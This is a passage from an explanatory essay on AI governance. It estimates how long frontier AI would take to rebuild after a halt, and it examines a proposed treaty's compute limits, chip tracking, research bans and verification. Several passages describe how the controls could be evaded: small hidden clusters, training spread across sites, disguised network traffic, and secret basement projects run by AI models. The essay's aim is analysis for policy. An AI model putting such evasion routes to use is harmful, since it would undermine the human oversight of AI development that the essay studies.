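If the unpublished methods were lost, engineers would still have the published ones and finished models to compare their work against. They would have to run large experiments to find out which settings and training tricks still work at full scale. DeepSeek's four-month lag on reasoning models and the usual Chinese lag of about seven months may both underestimate the rebuilding time, because the Chinese developers had their own secret methods and may have learned from American models' answers. A safer estimate is therefore **six months to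 two years**.

### After 5, 20 or 50 years

A halt also gives the other layers time to decay. The table assumes that governments ban new AI chips and the training of stronger models, but let people use existing models, maintain archives and make ordinary chips for phones and cars. Each entry is the time needed to rebuild after the halt ends. Estimates marked E are based mainly on a comparable case or a measurement, and those marked J are based on judgement.

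| Missing from the start | No halt | 5-year halt | 20-year halt | 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3–6 months (E) | 6–18 months (J) | 1–4 years (J) | 4–12 years (J) |
| Experts | 1–3 years (J) | 1–4 years (J) | 2–6 years (J) | 4–12 years (J) |
| AI chips and their factories | 3–8 years (E) | 3–8 years (E) | 4–10 years (J) | 5–15 years (J) |
| Private data | 1–3 years (E) | 1–3 years (J) | 2–5 years (J) | 4–12 years (J) |
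| Closed weights | 3–9 months (E) | 6–18 months (J) | 1–4 years (J) | 4–12 years (J) |
| Unpublished methods | 6–24 months (E) | 1–3 years (J) | 2–5 years (J) | 4–12 years (J) |

After five years, most engineers would still be working and most chips would still run, so developers would mainly need to update software, collect recent data and get back into practice. The estimate for missing chip factories doesn't change, because the ordinary chip industry would have kept its skills and equipment.

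Twenty years is harder to judge. Enough chips would probably survive for a large training run, but they would be scattered, old and hard to connect, and many of the engineers would be in their fifties. The Fogbank case suggests even the upper estimates could be too low, since the United States needed eight years to make the material again after an eleven-year gap. But AI developers would have much better records than Fogbank's makers had, and a failed training run is easier to study than a bad batch of a secret material.

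By the fiftieth year, nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model would have retired or died, and too few chips might still work for a large training run. Whichever layer was missing at first, rebuilders would need to train new experts and make new chips, and they could do both at once. The entries in the last column are therefore almost the same.

All the long estimates would be too high if ordinary chips kept improving. If compute per dollar grew 1.3-fold each year, the same money would buy about 190 times as much compute after two decades. Matching the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would then cost as much as 86 H100s do now. If a halt allowed this improvement, rebuilders would have plenty of suitable hardware even if every old AI chip had failed.

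### Losing several layers at once

Losing chips and experts together would be worse than losing either alone, because engineers need chips to practise on. While other people rebuilt the chip factories, engineers could learn the basics on gaming computers, but not how to run a cluster of thousands of chips. They also couldn't learn from the largest AI models, which would have nothing to run on. If rebuilding the factories took 3 to 8 years and learning to use large clusters took another 2 to 5, the total would be **5 to 13 years**.

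That still assumes the people who know how to make chips survive. If they were gone too, rebuilders would have to rediscover how to get a good yield from each machine, mostly from company records that leave a lot out. People who knew that EUV lithography worked and had old machines to take apart would probably be faster than its first developers. Rebuilding could still plausibly take **10 to 30 years**, though nobody has tested a loss on this scale.

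Other combinations would add less delay. If the closed weights and unpublished methods disappeared together, developers could no longer use the finished models to check whether a rediscovered method was as good as the original. Their staff would remember much of what they had done, though, so rebuilding might take one to three years. If the staff disappeared as well, open models, published methods and most of the code would remain, so the range would be closer to two to five years.

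A general collapse after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would differ from a deliberate halt. A government can end a halt with a decision, and power stations, universities, mines and chemical plants keep running during it. After a collapse, survivors might have to restore all of these before anyone could make a modern chip. They would also have more urgent uses for electricity than running a large cluster of AI chips.

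The archives would be in danger too. There might be nobody to copy ageing hard drives, and the longer-lasting film in Svalbard holds little of today's software. Printed papers would preserve the basic ideas, but these would be of little use until people had computers again.

Any estimate of how long such a recovery would take is a guess. GPT-3 appeared 73 years after the first transistor, in a world that was growing richer for most of that time. Survivors would know what was possible and could salvage equipment and materials, so they might need only a few decades if some industrial regions escaped serious damage. With a much smaller population and no working industry, they could need centuries. They would recover fastest if a small open model survived on a few ordinary computers with solar panels, because they could use it to learn chemistry, metalworking and electronics after losing their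 teachers.

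## Where would a lasting restraint have to act?

A halt leaves most of the ingredients in place, so governments that wanted it to last would have to stop people from recombining them. The most detailed plan for this is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that argues for a halt. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft is so strict because they think superintelligence might otherwise cause human extinction.

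### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Its main limits are numerical:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
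| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The ban starts well below the frontier. Olmo 3's largest version, which took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would be almost exactly at the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. Training runs in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, however much compute they took to train.

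Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared site. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Factories could keep making AI chips, but the United States and China could jointly cap yearly output at a level that let owners replace worn-out chips but not build up a stockpile. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, it would have to stop making AI chips.

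The cluster limit is meant to make a secret training run impractically slow. A cluster of n chips, each with a peak speed of s operations a second and running at a fraction u of that speed, performs C operations in

t = C / (n × s × u)

seconds. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent use and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. On either assumption, a small hidden cluster could easily break the monitoring rule but would need years to train a banned model from scratch.

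Improving an existing model would be easier. The same 16 chips would take about six months to reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, or ten weeks on the faster assumptions. They could also run a model with a trillion weights, so an unmonitored cluster would work well for using a frontier model, though not for training one.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, power use and public records. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

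### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips, like any fixed cap on compute, would lose their effect as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, after about four years, 16 H100s could take 18 days to train a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years' worth of progress. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such idea. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

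The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still build specialised tools, such as programs for medical diagnosis. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. A ban on teaching would affect skilled people as much as ideas, because experienced researchers could no longer train successors in the prohibited work. Tacit knowledge might then be lost over several decades, as MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped would happen with nuclear weapons, although papers already in circulation would survive.

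Estimates of how much research would continue illegally are guesses. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

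If progress were proportional to effort, a hundredfold saving in compute, which takes about four years at a rate of threefold a year, would take about 42 years with 10 percent of the effort and more than 400 with 1 percent. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who carried on might be unusually capable or determined, and AI models could do some of the work.

### How could inspectors check?

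Scher lists 28 possible verification methods, though five would help prevent violations rather than verify compliance in the usual sense. Some are familiar from policing and arms control, such as interviews, search warrants, informants and sting operations. Others would apply to organisations that had declared themselves, including AI developers that still ran existing models. Inspectors could work at these organisations full time, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978, or use an AI system to search all their code for forbidden experiments.

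The small number of experts would make a lasting restraint easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. In 2025 David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If many of these experts stopped publishing or changed jobs at once, an intelligence agency might notice.

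Scher considers whistleblowers among the most promising options because governments could start encouraging them immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families. By contrast, scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, though Scher suggests that even weak evidence from them could prompt further investigation.

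Another approach is to have inspectors review the code for every large run, since many ideas become valuable only at large scale. A secret group might develop a new training method on a few hidden chips, then try to use it on a large monitored cluster. Inspectors could spot the unfamiliar method there even if they had missed the research behind it. They would not have that chance if the group also had a large secret data centre.

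Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, especially if governments wait until AI models can do most AI research. Today a forbidden project needs both experts and chips, and the experts may reveal it. Once models can replace the experts, the project needs only chips and a copy of the right weights. Inspectors could screen what models do on monitored chips, which raises fewer legal objections than watching people. But they could not see what a model did on 16 chips in a basement. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify the research limits.

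### Narrower restraints

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes hard limits on computation without a general ban on research. An AI system could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit for training, and run at no more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Companies would also need licences for powerful systems. They would be liable for any harm done by a system they built that combined great capability, generality and autonomy, even without proof of negligence.

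Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A regulator could send it a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless the regulator regularly renewed their permission.

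Aguirre argues that controls on AI chips would need the cooperation of only a few large suppliers, and that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They estimate that developing security features that can withstand a state would take another two to five years, so their draft starts with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. The difference matters for the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use, because their owners could decline to install new controls.

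Governments could also rely on less ambitious measures, each of which leaves more of the layers alone:

| Restraint | Layers it acts on | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| The draft treaty | Chips, ideas, skilled people and new weights | Existing weights, published methods, small clusters |
| Aguirre's limits | Chips and new weights | Most research, data, models below the limits |
| Controls on suppliers alone | New chips | Chips already sold and whatever people do with them |
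| Secrecy and security at laboratories | Unpublished ideas, private code and data, closed weights | The laboratories' own progress, independent discovery |
| Voluntary commitments and norms | Skilled people and their employers | Anyone who does not take part |

Export controls have slowed China, as its chip output shows, but controls on suppliers don't restrain a country that already has plenty of chips. Better security at laboratories would slow their rivals but not the laboratories themselves. Scher expects better security to delay forbidden research at first, but points out that secret methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

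Voluntary restraint has worked for short periods. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the following year, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety guidelines and to avoid the most dangerous experiments. The field was small, and the scientists were temporarily giving up a few kinds of experiment, not their main product. Regulators relaxed many of the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

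### Training spread over many sites

In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange corrections to the weights at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication. With DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish between an organisation that links several of its own clusters and a project that relies on community contributions. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down.

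Any limit on cluster size has a serious weakness, because sites that each obey the limit could together train a banned model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers reports simulations in which training spread over small sites exceeded every existing or proposed compute threshold, at a high but not prohibitive cost. MIRI's own treaty depends on such thresholds, so MIRI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

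The draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so such a project would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory at unmonitored sites, which would restrict the size of the models they could train. Governments could also lower the limit on cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures would all make the controls more intrusive, and a capable group might disguise its traffic.

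*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the most sceptical view, from a researcher named Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require total control of the world's networked computers, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The review also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade, though it is unclear whether training spread across many sites can keep up with the frontier. Mueller's argument is strongest against a restraint that has to stop every violation. Governments that only want to make a banned run slower, more expensive and more likely to be detected can achieve something without total control.

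### Free inquiry and state power

A ban on research would restrict what scientists may study, publish and teach, possibly under threat of prison. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting only chips would let AI keep improving through better methods, and that the ban could be narrow. However, a method that makes a medical model learn faster may also help a general one, so officials would have to keep deciding which research was too general, and cautious scientists might avoid the whole area.

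American law has some precedents for restraining ideas. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention, and officials have applied it to hundreds of patent applications in cryptography. It is uncertain whether such powers could cover ordinary AI research. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government could classify ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves.

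A government that tracks researchers, reads their code and controls large computers to enforce a restraint could also use those powers against political opponents, as Scher acknowledges. Aguirre concedes that even his lighter scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race would be worse for liberty, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it, but someone who doubts either would be accepting a certain loss of freedom to prevent one that might never happen.

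### Would states cheat?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The case shows that a large state can hide a big scientific project for more than a decade, and that one informant can expose it. It does not show that inspections fail, because the treaty had no inspectors.

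Cheating may also start without a decision at the top. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which China joins a treaty in good faith, but laboratories and local officials then press regulators to overlook small violations, such as an under-reported training run. The violations accumulate because there is no independent regulator to resist the pressure. Companies in democracies lobby regulators too, though courts and journalists make this kind of collusion harder to hide.

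Scher and colleagues' draft provides for surprise inspections, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or bomb a facility if they have credible evidence that it is being used to develop superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but it would be less believable against a nuclear power because carrying it out would be extremely dangerous.

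### Lost benefits and endless upkeep

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most people would hardly notice a ban, since they could keep today's chatbots and researchers could keep developing medical AI under supervision. These exceptions would reduce the losses from a ban but not eliminate them. The strongest current models are general, so specialised tools would not replace every discovery that their successors might have made possible. Patients who would have benefited from those discoveries would be among those who lose out, without knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such losses because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and a reader who considers that unlikely will weigh the losses quite differently.

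Restraint may also become harder the longer governments wait. Barnett expects companies, armies and ordinary users to depend more on AI, and investors to bet on further progress. He considers better methods and the release of dangerous weights almost impossible to reverse, whereas a state that refused inspections could later accept them. He therefore recommends tracking chips now, even if governments never impose a halt.

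The controls would need constant revision. In 2025 a set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals owned one. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.3-fold a year, the same capacity would cost about $2,600 after 20 years. Officials would then have to monitor ordinary households or accept many unmonitored clusters. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on better AI chips. But progress in making phone and gaming chips could have a similar effect, so a lasting chip limit would eventually have to restrain much of the computer industry.

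### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

A restraint is easiest to maintain when hardly anyone wants to break it. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 to 1961 and spent about $1 billion. Engineers flew a reactor aboard a bomber powered by ordinary engines. President Kennedy then cancelled the programme. Long-range missiles and conventional bombers could do the same job, and a crash might have scattered radioactive material. Other countries had little to gain from nuclear-powered bombers, so no inspectors were needed to stop them from building a fleet.

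Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they are plainly useful to states. More than thirty countries have explored or considered building them, and most gave up. Sweden had a serious programme but abandoned it in the 1960s, under pressure from its cost, domestic opposition and a growing international norm against new nuclear powers. So a capable state may decline a powerful weapon. But the countries that gave up the bomb did not have to persuade the existing nuclear powers to do the same, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. An AI halt would require the leading powers themselves to stop.

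Almost everyone has complied with the restraint on starting pregnancies with edited human embryos. Many countries forbid it, and scientists widely condemn it. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the practice did not spread. Law and professional disapproval had kept it rare even though many laboratories could have tried it. But for those who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a restraint on AI would have to prevent even one violation.

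The basic methods of AI are public, like those of gene editing, but demand for AI is much stronger. A nuclear-powered bomber would have been useless until it was finished, whereas each new AI model can earn money while its developer works on the next. AI also has many developers, so no single government can end the work by cancelling a programme, as Kennedy did with the bomber. A serious accident might turn the public and investors against more capable models. Without such an event, a restraint on AI would have to work against demand for a long time.

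### Decades or for good?

Neither of the main proposals asks for a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting theirs once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse, agreement that the alignment methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop it. They expect this might take decades. Aguirre wants to gain time and leave the eventual decision to a better-informed public.

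The difference between a long halt and a permanent one is larger than it may seem, because small risks add up. If a restraint has a fixed chance q of collapsing each year, the chance that it survives t years is

(1 − q)ᵗ

A restraint with a 2 percent risk of ending each year would have a 67 percent chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the true risk for an AI treaty, but even a treaty without an end date can end. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most of their medium-range missiles for an unlimited time. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

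A halt of a few decades could keep the chips running under supervision, as the draft treaty does. People would still benefit from existing models, but a government that expelled the inspectors would already have large clusters and people who knew how to operate them, so it might train a new frontier model within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. Both countries would have to trust that nobody would use the switches by mistake or in an unrelated war.

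Governments would have stronger reasons to destroy the chips and close the factories that make them if the restraint were meant to be permanent. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others much longer to respond. They decided against these measures because they think inspectors can keep track of the chips, and because people would lose the use of existing AI.
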